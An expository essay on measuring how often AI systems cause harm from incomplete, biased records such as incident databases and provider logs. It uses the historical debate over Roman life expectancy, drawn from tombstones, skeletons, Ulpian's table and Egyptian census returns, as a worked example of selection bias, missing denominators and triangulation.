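# Estimating how often AI systems cause harm from biased sources, with the Roman life expectancy debate as a model

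## Why partial records are used to estimate how common a harm is

Historians, epidemiologists and criminologists often need to know how common something was in a population where nobody counted it. They work from records that people made for other reasons, such as taxing a household, honouring a dead relative, running a business or publishing a newspaper. Each source omits some cases, and the omissions usually follow a pattern. Researchers have to work out who is missing from each source and how much their absence shifts the figures, then judge what the sources support together.

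Historians disagree about life expectancy in the Roman Empire, for which no register of deaths survives. They have tombstones, skeletons, a legal table for valuing annuities and some 300 census returns from Egypt, none of them a fair sample of the empire. Scheidel (2008), in *Demography*, gives twenty to thirty years as the conventional range for life expectancy at birth, and finds the Egyptian returns broadly consistent with twenty-two to twenty-five. Bruce Frier, a leading advocate of a low figure, argued in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review that even twenty-five is too high and that the evidence points to the low twenties. He was reviewing a book by Tim Parkin, who thought all of these sources too biased to use. A few years' difference matters because a life expectancy of thirty is 50% higher than one of twenty, which greatly changes how many children each woman must bear to keep the population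 steady. A figure in the low twenties would also put Rome below the worst levels on record for early modern Europe.

Researchers studying how often AI systems in public use harm people face a similar gap, because nobody keeps a general register of these harms either. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the reporting laws as narrow. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents for some kinds of system, but no authority has a mandate to pool or publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers and the most serious events. The public record consists mostly of incident databases, which volunteers and researchers compile from news coverage. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in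 October 2025. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which supplied the data for *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), held 1,498 in June 2026. General-purpose AI systems have reached billions of users, and Mengesha and colleagues think the databases record only a fraction of the harms.

Other available material includes provider logs, user reports and red-team findings. Provider logs are the records an AI company keeps of conversations and user accounts on its own service. User reports are complaints and descriptions of harm that people send to a company, regulator, journalist or public database. Red-team findings are the results of tests in which testers choose inputs meant to make a system fail.

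### Life expectancy at birth and the life table

Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years a newborn would live under the death rates of a given population. It is easy to misread as the age at which people typically died. If 50 of a village's 100 newborns die in childhood, at an average age of 2, and the other 50 grow up and die at an average age of 48, life expectancy at birth is (50 × 2 + 50 × 48) / 100 = 25 years. Yet hardly anyone in the village dies at 25, and a child who reaches ten can expect to live another 38 years. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2017) notes that a population can have a low life expectancy at birth and still contain many old people, and calls this a common source of confusion.

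Demographers calculate life expectancy with a life table, which gives the probability at each age of dying before the next. One table that Frier has used for Rome starts with 100,000 newborn girls. About 31% die in their first year, which leaves 69,444. About 22% of those die before their fifth birthday, which leaves 54,456, and the table continues until nobody remains. The total number of years they live, divided by 100,000, gives a life expectancy of 25.0 years. Nearly a quarter of the girls reach fifty, as do more than half of those who reach twenty.

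Roman evidence doesn't supply all those death rates, so historians take them from a model life table, a standard schedule that demographers build from well-recorded populations and use to fill gaps in poor data. The course notes *Model Life Tables* (2017) describe how Ansley Coale and Paul Demeny made the best-known set. They collected life tables from countries with reliable statistics, mostly in Europe, and used regression to derive four families of typical patterns. According to the United Nations' *Model Life Tables*, such tables are meant mainly for developing countries and for estimating historic populations. For example, a historian who can estimate survival among Roman adults picks the schedule that fits best and reads the missing infant death rates from it.

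That step assumes that child and adult mortality are related as they were in the populations behind the tables, but they may not be. Scheidel (2001), in *Roman Age Structure*, cites England in the 1680s, where deaths up to age fifteen matched a model table with a life expectancy of 36 years, while adult deaths came closest to one with 21. A historian with only the adult deaths would have put English life expectancy about fifteen years below the figure implied by the child deaths.

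### Counts, denominators and prevalence

For AI harm, the quantity of interest is usually a prevalence, the share of a defined population of people, conversations or accounts in which a harm occurs in a defined period. OpenAI published a figure of this form in October 2025, reporting that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues use this figure in their own estimates. It counts signs of danger to the user rather than harm done by the chatbot. At the roughly 850 million weekly users ChatGPT had by December 2025, the share would come to about 1.3 million people a week.

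A rate of harm needs a numerator, the count of cases, and a denominator, the number of opportunities for a case to occur (the exposure). Suppose a chatbot gives 40 dangerous replies in 100,000 conversations one year and 80 in 400,000 the next. The rate has halved, from 4 to 2 per 10,000, even though the count has doubled. Incident databases hold only the numerator. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a doubling of reported harms could mean that systems fail more often, that reporting or detection has improved, or that people use twice as much AI. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) treats the rise in the Stanford AI Index's totals, from 149 incidents in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, as a sign that deployment is outrunning safety work, but the totals alone can't establish that.

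Mengesha and colleagues estimated that bad responses in American chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025, while the number of conversations tripled. More people therefore received a bad response, even though each conversation was less likely to produce one. The estimate relies on OpenAI's figures for every company's chatbot, so it is uncertain how far that likelihood fell.

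The Egyptian census returns can be used to estimate life expectancy, household size and marriage rates. *Quantifying antiquity* explains that they cannot be used to estimate the total population, because they are a scattering of individual returns. An incident database has the opposite limitation, since it gives a partial count of harms but no rate. To calculate a rate, the analyst must also decide which opportunities for harm to count, because the same harms produce different rates per conversation, per user and per hour of use.

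### Why a larger sample does not remove bias

Selection bias is error that arises because a source is more likely to include some cases than others. Suppose families in the village above put up a gravestone for every adult who dies and none for children. Every stone is accurate, but a historian who averages the ages on them gets 48 years, when the true life expectancy is 25.

AI incident records are slanted in a similar way. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that its method favours acute, legally visible and alarming events. Journalists report lawsuits and deaths, but a slowly forming dependency on a chatbot rarely gives them an event to report. If 100 people suffer a sudden harm and 900 a slow one, and the press covers half of the sudden cases but one in a hundred of the slow ones, a database built from press reports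 will hold 50 sudden cases and 9 slow ones. Its readers would conclude that about 85% of harms are sudden, when the true share is 10%.

Measurement error is a different problem, in which a case appears in the source but is recorded incorrectly. An analyst may judge the skeleton of a sixty-year-old to be forty-five, or a reviewer may mistake a crime novelist's question for a real plan. Even small error rates matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. If reviewers wrongly flagged one extra user in every thousand, a true prevalence of 0.15% would appear as 0.25%, which is two-thirds too high.

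More data helps with only one sort of error. Random error is the luck of the draw, and it shrinks as the sample grows, because unusually high and unusually low cases cancel out. If adult ages at death in the village have a standard deviation of 20 years (a measure of how widely they spread), the average from *n* randomly chosen gravestones will typically miss the average of all the stones by 20/√*n* years. That is 2 years for 100 stones and 0.2 years for 10,000. The gap between the stones and the village, however, stays at 23 years. For a bias *b* and a standard deviation *s*, the typical total error is

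√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*),

which comes to 23.09 years with 100 stones and 23.00 with 10,000. The extra 9,900 stones have bought almost nothing except a narrower margin of error around the wrong number. The same holds for an AI company with ten million conversations in its logs, if the question concerns people who use a rival's service or run a downloaded model on their own computers.

A biased source can still be informative if the researcher knows whether the bias pushes the estimate up or down. Gravestones that omit children make lives look too long, so the village's life expectancy must be below 48. News-based databases omit most harms, so their counts are a minimum, provided the cases are genuine. That minimum may be far below the true number. For 2024, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching cases in the AI Incident Database, both suicides, and estimated from other sources that chatbots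 had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million American conversations. The two figures measure different things, since most bad replies don't end in a death, and that is much of the reason the database count is a poor guide to how common such replies are.

Researchers can often estimate a frequency better from several sources with different biases than from one. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define triangulation as integrating results from several approaches whose main biases differ and are largely unrelated. They ask researchers to state the expected direction of each bias and, ideally, to include approaches that err in opposite directions. They write about the causes of disease, but the same reasoning applies to frequencies. Suppose a company surveys all its customers about harm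 from its chatbot, and 3% report a harm. That figure is probably too high, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer. A second survey covers only customers who renewed their subscriptions, and 2% report a harm. That figure is probably too low, because many of the worst affected have already left. If the researcher is right about both directions and sampling error is small, the true share lies between 2% and 3%.

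Repeating the first survey ten times would not have provided those upper and lower limits. Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025), in *Evidence triangulation in health research*, point out that a meta-analysis, which statistically pools similar studies, keeps all the assumptions of those studies. Both that paper and the commentary *Triangulation in biomedical research* caution that even different methods may agree because of a similar bias.

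### Misuse and harm

Counts of AI problems often mix misuse with harm. Misuse depends on what a person is trying to do with a system, such as defraud, attack or abuse someone, while harm depends on what happens to people. A chatbot that tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine can cause harm even though nobody misused it. When a chatbot refuses to help someone commit fraud, that person has attempted misuse but harmed nobody.

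Sources differ in which of the two they record. Provider logs contain the request, and sometimes enough context to guess at the purpose, but rarely what happened afterwards. A police report or a news story starts from the victim's loss and may not mention that AI was involved. Most failed attempts are missing from public sources because attackers do not declare themselves and, as Mengesha and colleagues observe, failed attacks go unreported. These researchers could not reach a classification for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

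Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to write a scam message. It refuses 900 of them and writes a message for the other 100. Most of those messages fool no one, and five people lose money. The company's logs contain 1,000 attempts at misuse, while the police have at most five cases of harm. The counts differ by a factor of at least 200, even though neither record contains a mistake.

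## What each Roman source records and whom it leaves out

### Tombstones

Families, friends and army comrades put up tombstones to honour the dead, and often included the age at death. *Age-rounding, Illiteracy and Social Differentiation in the Roman Empire* (Duncan-Jones, 1977) puts the number of surviving inscriptions that give this age at more than 40,000, mainly from the first three centuries AD and the western half of the empire. For a long time scholars averaged these ages and treated the result as Roman life expectancy.

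Pflaumer (2023), in *Analyzing Age at Death from Roman Epitaph Inscriptions*, re-examined nearly 43,000 inscriptions collected by the Hungarian scholar Szilágyi. Average age at death ranged from 21 to 47 across the European cities and provinces, partly because their populations differed. At Mainz, which began as a military camp, soldiers make up 88% of the people with a recorded age, and their inscriptions include no childhood deaths. The average age on men's stones is 29 in mostly civilian places and 34.5 in those with the most soldiers. Women are underrepresented everywhere, with 9,681 recorded in Europe against 15,173 men. The poor could not afford inscribed stones and the upper classes generally left ages off, so the stones with ages come mainly from townspeople between the two.

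Keith Hopkins made the decisive case against the averages in "On the Probable Age Structure of the Roman Population" (1966). He compared the ages on tombstones with model life tables and found them "mostly demographically impossible and always highly improbable", as the archaeologist Rebecca Gowland quotes him in *Age, ageism and osteological bias*. He argued that the stones reflect habits of commemoration. Whether a dead person got a stone with an age on it depended on how old they were, their sex and local custom. Éry (1969), in *Investigations on the Demographic Source Value of Tomb Stones*, reports Hopkins's view that the social factors behind these customs are almost too intricate to measure.

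Infants and small children are the largest group without tombstones. Old people are the next largest, at least in the city of Rome, where families usually gave the age of someone who died young but less often gave the age of someone who died old. The life table that Frier has used for Rome illustrates how these gaps can distort the average age at death. In a population of constant size with those death rates, women die at an average age of 25.0. Leaving out girls who die before ten raises the average to 47.5, and also leaving out women who die after fifty lowers it to 31.0. A historian using only the remaining stones would get an average only six years too high, even though nearly three quarters of the dead had no stone, because two large errors happen to partly cancel. Pflaumer cites Scheidel's judgement that ages from epitaphs match a believable pattern only occasionally, and then by chance.

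The recorded ages are often wrong too. Aurelius Isidorus, a prosperous Egyptian landowner, evidently didn't know how old he was. Papyri give his age as 35 in April 297, 37 in April 308, 40 that August, 45 in the first half of 309 and 40 again in June. If people know their ages, about 20% of the ages they give will be multiples of five. Duncan-Jones measured the excess on tombstones, and his index implies a share of about 54% for ordinary civilian men in Italy outside Rome, 60% for freedmen and slaves, and 32% for town councillors. Soldiers also rounded their ages but hardly rounded their years of service, which the army recorded, so ignorance is a better explanation for the rounding than a preference for multiples of five.

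Rounding to the nearest five barely changes an average, since some ages go up and others down. Exaggeration among the old distorts it more because it only raises ages. In a set of 10,697 North African ages that Hopkins examined, 7% were over ninety, compared with less than 1% in Rome. In Frier's table, about one in 870 women who reach ten lives to ninety, and even fewer men do. Better health in Africa could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

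The African stones almost always give an age, whether the person died young or old, so Frier accepts the death rates they imply for ages of about five to fifty. He finds that these rates support a life expectancy at birth in the low twenties. Pflaumer notes that average ages at death are higher in Africa than in Europe, and thinks Africans may have lived longer, perhaps because of a better climate or fewer epidemics. But the custom of recording old people's ages would also raise the average, and no one can separate the two effects using the stones alone. Pflaumer concludes that epitaphs can't be used to estimate life expectancy.

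Durand (1960), in *Mortality Estimates from Roman Tombstone Inscriptions*, discarded the ages he trusted least. Children were missing, ages past forty or fifty were exaggerated, and younger women's ages were probably understated. From the remaining ages, those of men who died between fifteen and forty-two, he estimated a life expectancy at birth of 15 to 25 years for the towns of the western empire in the first and second centuries. He thought 25 or 30 more likely for the empire as a whole.

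Durand's selection works only if a man who died at twenty was about as likely to get a stone with an age on it as a man who died at forty. In the male version of Frier's table, about half of all deaths between fifteen and forty-two occur before thirty. If families were twice as likely to record the age of the younger men, two thirds of the stones would belong to men under thirty, and a historian would infer a life expectancy that was too low. Pflaumer finds the stones generally inaccurate even between ages ten and sixty, which suggests that the worry is justified. Historians also still have to take infant death rates from a model life table. In 2001 Scheidel described the demographic analysis of epitaphs as "largely discredited".

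### Skeletons

Burial was much more common than an inscribed tombstone. Gowland thinks that Romans of all classes and ages probably received some kind of burial, so cemeteries should contain many of the people whom inscriptions omit. However, skeletons have no recorded age, so archaeologists have to estimate it.

Infant bones contain little mineral and decay easily. This is one reason infants are scarce in excavated cemeteries, which makes lives look longer than they were. Old people's bones also decay faster, since bone mass peaks at around twenty and then falls by about 1% a year. Even cemeteries of ordinary people can underrepresent some adults. *Unsanitary Urbanism?*, a study of 138 skeletons from just outside Rome's walls and 45 from its suburbs, found too few women, although most of the burials were of lower-class types.

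A cemetery may hold several generations whom archaeologists can't firmly date, so they can't tell an ordinary century from one with an epidemic. They also don't know whether the population was growing, which affects the ages of the dead. A growing village has more children for each old person than a village of constant size, so children make up a larger share of its deaths even if the risk of dying at each age is the same. Gowland notes that the ages in a cemetery reflect fertility more than mortality.

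Children's skeletons are fairly easy to age because growth follows a regular timetable. Adult skeletons show only wear, which depends on diet, work, illness and inheritance as well as age. Osteologists look mostly at two joint surfaces of the pelvis and at the molars, and compare each skeleton with a reference collection of people whose ages are known. In 1982 Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel and Claude Masset showed that the resulting estimates partly reproduce the ages in the collection.

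Age estimates from skeletons can be wrong when the reference collection has a different mix of ages from the cemetery. Suppose a certain degree of wear occurs in 40% of adults under fifty and 60% of adults over fifty. In a reference collection of 90 younger and 10 older adults, 42 skeletons have this wear, and 36 of them belong to people under fifty. An osteologist trained on that collection will therefore assign a skeleton with this wear to someone under fifty. But in a cemetery with 50 adults from each age group, 50 skeletons have this wear, and 30 of them belong to people over fifty. Some reference collections were this lopsided, including one made up of young American soldiers killed in war. The estimates usually show too few old people and a suspicious peak of deaths at around thirty-five, which makes adult lives look too short.

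Newer methods use Bayesian statistics. The analyst first assumes how common each age at death is likely to be, then revises that assumption using the bones. Gowland applied one of these methods to adults from four late Roman cemeteries in Britain, estimating the spread of ages in each cemetery without first assigning an age to each skeleton. The peak at 35 disappeared, and the two pelvic joints gave similar results. At two of the sites, Cassington and Victoria Road, the ages fitted a life expectancy of about 30.

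That figure needs to be treated with care because Gowland started from a model life table with a life expectancy of 30. She repeated the analysis for one cemetery, Lankhills, with a starting figure of 20, and reports no marked change in the ages of the adult dead. She also points out that the four sites gave different results, which would not have happened if the method simply reproduced its starting assumption. Both checks support the estimated adult ages. They do not show that the 30 is an independent measurement of life expectancy at birth, because Lankhills was not one of the two sites that yielded it and the study left out children.

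Poor preservation also limits these methods. Of 307 adults at Lankhills, only 114 had a usable joint surface at the back of the pelvis and 67 at the front. If the unusable skeletons belonged mostly to old people, the people buried there would still appear to have died younger than they did. Gowland tested for this in eighteenth-century burials from Spitalfields in London, where the ages at death are known, and found no clear link between age and preservation. She acknowledges that this may not hold for older and more decayed bones.

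The Roman cemeteries of Hungary, in the former province of Pannonia, have figured more in the life expectancy debate than the British ones. Frier devoted a paper to them in 1983, but later wrote only that they "may provide some additional support" for a low figure. Parkin called some scholars' optimism about using skeletons for detailed Roman demography "wholly unjustified".

### Ulpian's table

The *Digest*, the collection of legal extracts that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, preserves a short table of numbers by age (35.2.68). The jurist Aemilius Macer recorded it while writing about the 5% Roman inheritance tax, probably in the 230s. He attributes the table to Ulpian, a more famous jurist of the previous generation, and adds an older, cruder rule that officials customarily used.

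| Age of the person receiving the bequest | Ulpian's figure | Customary figure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 20–24 | 28 | 30 |
| 25–29 | 25 | 30 |
| 30–34 | 22 | 60 minus age |
| 35–39 | 20 | 60 minus age |
| 40–49 | 59 minus age | 60 minus age |
| 50–54 | 9 | 60 minus age |
| 55–59 | 7 | 60 minus age |
| 60 and over | 5 | perhaps 0 |

Officials used the table to value bequests that paid an income every year for life. If a will left a woman of thirty-two an income of 100 a year, they multiplied it by 22 to get 2,200 and charged 5% of that, or 110. The multiplier looks like an estimate of how many more years she would live.

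Historians disagree about whether anyone had counted deaths to produce the table. Read as life expectancies, some of its figures are impossible. A person of twenty-four should live to 52 (24 + 28), but a year later the same person should live only to 50 (25 + 25), and surviving another year can't lower the age at which someone can expect to die. Between forty and forty-nine the expected age at death stays at 59, which would mean that nobody dies in their forties. Hopkins concluded that the table was impossible and not drawn from data, and Parkin called it good guesswork. Frier replied that the jumps are matters of style, and that the table had to be accurate only for its legal purpose. Children seldom received the kind of bequest it covered, so a careless figure for them would have mattered little.

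De Vries and Zwalve go further than Frier. According to Pflaumer's *A Demometric Analysis of Ulpian's Table*, they think the compilers must have used real demographic data, partly from tombstones. Up to age forty, the table's death rates closely resemble those from 9,980 epitaphs. But if the compilers did use tombstones, the table would share their errors, and the resemblance would not be evidence that either was right. After forty-five, mortality in the table rises much more steeply than in life tables built from data. Pflaumer wonders whether the compilers based that part on the ancient belief that life ends at seventy or eighty.

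It is also unclear whose lives the table describes. Richard Duncan-Jones has suggested that it describes slaves and former slaves, because they usually received the maintenance grants in a master's will. Pliny the Younger, for example, provided for 100 of his freedmen. If such people died earlier than the rest of the population, the table understates how long Romans lived.

To estimate life expectancy at birth from these figures, Frier interpreted each one as a median, the number of years after which half the people of that age would be dead. He set aside the figure for children and filled the gap from a model life table, a step he called the weakest point of his reconstruction. His estimate was about 21 years.

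Pflaumer (2015), in *Estimations of the Roman Life Expectancy Using Ulpian's Table*, tested how much the estimate depends on that step. Using Frier's child mortality and a different curve for adults, he got 21.8 years, with about 41% of newborns reaching twenty. He then varied the children's death rates while keeping the adults' fixed. Life expectancy rises to about 26 if half of newborns reach twenty. Using the shares who survived childhood in some eighteenth- and nineteenth-century populations (49% to 58%) gives 25.6 to 30.1 years. The adult figures in Ulpian's table are therefore compatible with almost any life expectancy from 20 to 30, and most of the disagreement is over children, whom the table barely covers.

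Pflaumer also considered whether the multipliers might be prices. A buyer who could earn interest elsewhere would pay less than 22 times the annual sum for an income expected to last 22 years. The figures fit an interest rate of about 1.5% quite well, but a Roman of twenty would then have a median of 40 more years to live, which Pflaumer thinks is very high by eighteenth-century standards.

### Census returns from Egypt

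The Roman government of Egypt held a census every fourteen years, largely to collect the poll tax, and each household filed a return listing its members. In the preface to *The Demography of Roman Egypt* (1994), Bagnall and Frier date the surviving returns to between AD 11/12 and 257/258. Reviewing the book in *Parkin on Bagnall and Frier, Demography of Roman Egypt* (1995), Parkin judged the returns perhaps the best demographic data in Western history before the fifteenth century.

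A census return lists the living, so life expectancy has to be inferred from how the numbers fall with age. *Female life expectancy*, the book's chapter on women, uses the reported ages of 337 women. The five-year age groups under 25 average more than 35 women each, while those from 55 to 79 average only five. The chapter suggests that perhaps as few as a fifth of women survived from their teens to their sixties. Bagnall and Frier matched the whole age pattern to a model life table and estimated female life expectancy at birth at about 22.5 years, in a population growing by roughly 0.2% a year.

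Population growth, like high mortality, lowers the proportion of old people. At 0.2% growth a year, women of sixty come from a generation about 10% smaller at birth than that of girls of ten, and faster growth would widen the difference. If the population grew faster than Bagnall and Frier supposed, growth explains some of the shortage of older women that they attributed to deaths, and life expectancy was higher than 22.5 years. The sample is also small, with only about 25 women aged fifty-five to seventy-nine.

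Parkin notes that the people who filed the returns often left out young girls, and that infant mortality can't be measured from the returns at all. Older adults also seem to have overstated their ages, since the returns otherwise imply that many women gave birth in their forties and one at fifty-one. The returns also list a mother aged nine. Missing girls and overstated ages both make the population look older, which raises the estimate of life expectancy.

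Men had an extra reason to avoid being counted, because they owed the poll tax. Boys often disappear from the returns at around the age when they became liable, which makes men appear to live longer than they did. Suppose a village has 100 men in their twenties and 50 in their fifties. If 30 of the younger men hide from the tax collector, the returns show 70 and 50, and the share who appear to survive from one age to the other rises from 50% to 71%. According to Scheidel, some of the male age data from Egypt fit a life expectancy of 44.5 years, a level the country did not reach until the mid-twentieth century. Bagnall and Frier therefore treat the results of their chapter on 350 men, *Male life expectancy and the sex ratio*, as tentative, and assume that men lived about as long as women.

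Parkin found the women's table convincing and the men's much less so, and he doubted how far either applied beyond the places that produced the papyri. About three quarters of the returns come from two districts, and none from Alexandria, the capital. Nearly nine in ten of the usable ones date from 103 to 215. Townspeople are heavily over-represented. Bagnall and Frier corrected for this by giving the villages more weight, but they could not correct so easily for social class. The families whose papers survived may have been slightly richer than average, and the historian Brent Shaw has argued that most were descendants of Greek settlers. Parkin thought Shaw might be overstating this, but still considered 300 returns thin evidence for conclusions about an empire of some 60 million people. Scheidel is stricter, and holds that regional data of any quality can neither confirm nor refute a claim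 about the whole empire.

### Councillors and emperors

Ancient writers and official lists record the ages of a few prominent men. These records include nobody who died in childhood and hardly anyone who was poor, but historians can still use them to study how long prominent men lived after reaching a given age.

A list from AD 223 names the town councillors of Canusium, in southern Italy. According to Pflaumer, Duncan-Jones used it to estimate that a councillor aged 25 could expect to live another 32 to 34 years. The male version of Frier's life table gives 26.6 years. The councillors may have lived longer because they were wealthy, or the table's figure may be too low.

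The emperors' ages at death suggest longer lives. Eleven of those who reigned between Augustus and Septimius Severus are usually thought to have died of natural causes, at an average age of about 63. But they had to live long enough to become emperor, and on average they took power at about 46. Counting Augustus from 27 BC, they survived for an average of 16.7 years after that, close to the 16.4 years that a man of 45 could expect in Frier's life table.

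The match is closer than a sample of eleven emperors can justify. Their reigns ranged from 16 months to 40 years, with a standard deviation of about 11 years, so chance alone makes the average uncertain by more than three years. Leaving out the murdered emperors probably also shortens the average, because an emperor who would otherwise have lived longer had more years in which he could be murdered. The reigns are consistent with Frier's table, but also with one that has noticeably lower mortality.

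### The sources compared

Estimates are for life expectancy at birth unless marked otherwise.

| Source | Main omissions and errors | Direction of bias | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tombstones, European provinces | Infants, the poor, country people; in Rome, many of the old | Missing infants push it up; missing old people push it down | 15–25 years for western towns (Durand); average age at death 21–47, depending on place |
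| Tombstones, North Africa | Infants and children; exaggerated old ages | Up | Low twenties, from ages 5–50 only (Frier) |
| Skeletons | Infants; old adults who decay or look younger than they were | Missing infants push it up; errors about the old push it down | About 30 at two British cemeteries, from a starting assumption of 30 (Gowland) |
| Ulpian's table | Realistic figures for children; perhaps everyone except slaves and freedmen | Probably down, if it describes slaves and freedmen; unknown for children | About 21 (Frier); 20–30 (Pflaumer) |
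| Egyptian census, women | Infants, some girls, Alexandria; exaggerated old ages | Up for missing girls and exaggerated ages; down if the population grew faster than assumed | About 22.5 (Bagnall and Frier) |
| Egyptian census, men | As for women, plus young men avoiding the poll tax | Up, strongly | Roughly the same as women, by assumption |
| Councillors and emperors | The poor and everyone who died young | Up | None at birth; 32–34 more years at age 25 for councillors |

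## How historians combined the Roman sources, and the dispute over their agreement

Most of the Roman estimates fall in the low twenties, although jurists, African families and Egyptian householders recorded ages for quite different purposes. Frier's case for a life expectancy below 25 depends on that agreement. In his review of Parkin's book, he conceded that no single source gives a precise figure, but argued that what matters is the sources' "convergence and cumulative weight". He cited Ulpian's table, the African epitaphs, the Egyptian census returns and, with less confidence, the Hungarian cemeteries.

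Parkin rejected all of these sources and relied on comparison with other societies, which suggested a range of 20 to 30 years. He took the midpoint as an illustration. Frier called this idle speculation. He also thought the range too narrow, because premodern populations quite often reached a life expectancy of up to 40. *Estimates of Life Expectancy in Various High Mortality Populations*, for instance, gives 38.5 years for Swedish women in the 1750s. If Frier is right about the range, comparison alone leaves a range of about twenty years, and only ancient evidence can narrow it.

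Frier replied to the charge of bias that historians work with biased sources every day. Nobody proposes to write about the reign of Tiberius without Tacitus, however slanted his account. The historian's task, on this view, is to find the cause of a bias and correct for it where possible. Frier also accused Parkin of confusing the question of whether anyone can calculate a death rate from an ancient source with the question of how much confidence the result deserves. Frier was more optimistic about calculating a rate than about how far to trust it.

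Historians can correct a biased source well when they can measure the bias with outside evidence. Suppose half the people in the surviving Egyptian returns lived in towns, where 4% of residents were over sixty, and half in villages, where 7% were. The raw share over sixty is 5.5%. If two thirds of the population actually lived in villages, the corrected share is (4 + 7 + 7) / 3 = 6%. Bagnall and Frier made this kind of correction using other evidence about the size of Egyptian towns and villages, but nobody has comparable evidence about how many infants are missing from the returns.

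By 1995 the two sides had moved closer. Parkin called the Egyptian figure of 22.5 years highly plausible because it agreed with evidence from other societies and, "for what it is worth", with the little that other ancient sources suggest. He thought life expectancy was probably fairly similar across the empire, with some variation by region and period, but that the Egyptian returns could not prove this.

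### Choices behind the agreement

The sources agree only after historians have decided which parts of them to use. Raw averages from tombstones differ widely by region. Éry cites an average age at death of 22.6 years for the city of Rome, while some African averages come close to life expectancy in the most developed industrial countries around 1900. She attributes the contrast to custom, with Italians putting up inscriptions mainly for children and the young, Africans mainly for the old, and people in Spain, Germany and Britain mainly for adults in their prime. Frier rightly does not count Rome's average as support, even though it is almost identical to the Egyptian estimate of 22.5.

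Frier trusted the African stones because they almost always include an age, but that does not explain how he chose which ages to use. In the review he accepted the death rates for ages 5 to 50. In a survey published in 2000, which Scheidel quotes, he accepted the rates for ages 10 to 44 for men and 10 to 54 for women because he considered them credible.

Hopkins had objected to this kind of reasoning in 1966, arguing that believable death rates at certain ages do not prove that the stones record deaths accurately at those ages. A historian would need separate grounds, such as evidence that Africans commemorated everyone who died. Scheidel thinks nobody has met this standard. African men were 1.37 times as likely as women to have an inscription, so families were evidently selecting whom to commemorate. The women's ages at death match the model table only from 10 to 20, and between 25 and 40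 they imply higher death rates than the most pessimistic table in the set.

Tombstones can misrepresent deaths among adults as well as children. The demographer Louis Henry compared inscriptions from a small French town in 1833–34 with the official register of deaths, and Éry reports the results. The inscriptions included 75% too few people under fifteen, 50% too many women aged 15 to 34, and 15% too many men aged 35 to 75. A historian who excluded the children would still have overestimated the death rate among young women.

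Choosing data because they look plausible can produce agreement by itself. Suppose tombstones from 48 places imply life expectancies spread evenly between 15 and 45 years, and the differences come entirely from local customs. About 16 of the 48 figures will fall between 20 and 30. A historian who keeps those 16 and rejects the others as absurd will be left with figures that agree on about 25 years, even if the true figure is 35.

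The Hungarian evidence adds little. Frier estimated that one cemetery he used, Keszthely-Dobogó, served a community of only about 125 people. It contained roughly 50 men over twenty but only 33 women, and Scheidel criticises Frier for leaving out this imbalance.

In 1992, two years before Bagnall and Frier published their full analysis, Parkin had already ranked the Egyptian returns as the best demographic source from antiquity, so historians did not come to trust them only because they liked the answer. Selection could explain why the African stones agree with the returns, but not the Egyptian figure itself. That figure has to be judged by Bagnall and Frier's method, which involved a model life table.

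### Scheidel's objection to the model life table

Scheidel used these tables before he criticized them. Bagnall (1997), reviewing *Measuring Sex, Age and Death in the Roman Empire*, reports Scheidel's earlier argument that the women's ages in the returns fit the model table even better after correcting for people's preference for certain final digits. In 2001 Scheidel questioned the tables themselves and acknowledged that some of his earlier work had applied them too optimistically.

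Historians have to take infant death rates from whichever model life table best fits the adults. If they do this for the tombstones, Ulpian's table and the census returns, they are in effect using the same assumption about infants three times. The three estimates of life expectancy at birth will then agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because much of each estimate comes from the models.

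Historians also use the models to decide which adult ages to believe. Scheidel argues that this undermines arguments based on the sources' agreement, because historians have tested the sources' quality only by how well they fit Coale and Demeny's tables. Coale and Demeny warned against generalising from a table without carefully checking its validity. But for a population with no death registers, historians have little to check a table against except other model tables.

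Child and adult mortality can diverge, as they did in England in the 1680s, because they have different causes. Infant mortality depends heavily on feeding practices. Early weaning exposes a baby to infections that have little effect on its parents, and the Greek physician Soranus mentions people who gave babies cereal food at forty days because they found nursing a burden. Tuberculosis kills many people in their early twenties, an age at which the model tables show relatively few deaths. Populations with the same life expectancy at age twenty have lost from 15% to 35% of their infants in the first year.

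Death rates can differ from the models among adults too. Coale and Demeny number their tables by level, with level 1 the deadliest. In one set of records from rural China that Scheidel cites, men aged 21 to 35 died at the rates of level 12, while men over 51 died at those of levels 3 to 5. Women in their late teens died at rates eight levels worse than level 1. A historian who had records of only the younger men would have concluded that the population was fairly healthy.

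Bagnall and Frier also estimated the growth of the Egyptian population from the same ages they used to estimate mortality. Scheidel calls this technically impossible, because rapid growth reduces the share of older people just as high mortality does. Suppose a village has 100 women aged 25 and 40 women aged 55. If the number of births has been constant, 40% of women survive from 25 to 55. If births have been growing by 1% a year, the older generation was about 26% smaller, so only 74 women were 25 thirty years ago, and the survival rate is 40/74, or 54%. The same ages fit both rates, so choosing between them requires outside evidence about growth.

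The returns are so few that they fit several answers even if the model is correct. Scheidel took the equivalent of 141 village women aged 15 to 69 and found that 51% were under 35. That share is statistically compatible with every table from level 1 to level 6 of Model West, the Coale and Demeny family that Frier prefers. Across those levels, female life expectancy at birth rises from 20 to 32.5 years. The test is crude, since dividing the women into only two age groups discards information, but it suggests that the sample cannot support a figure as exact as 22.5 years.

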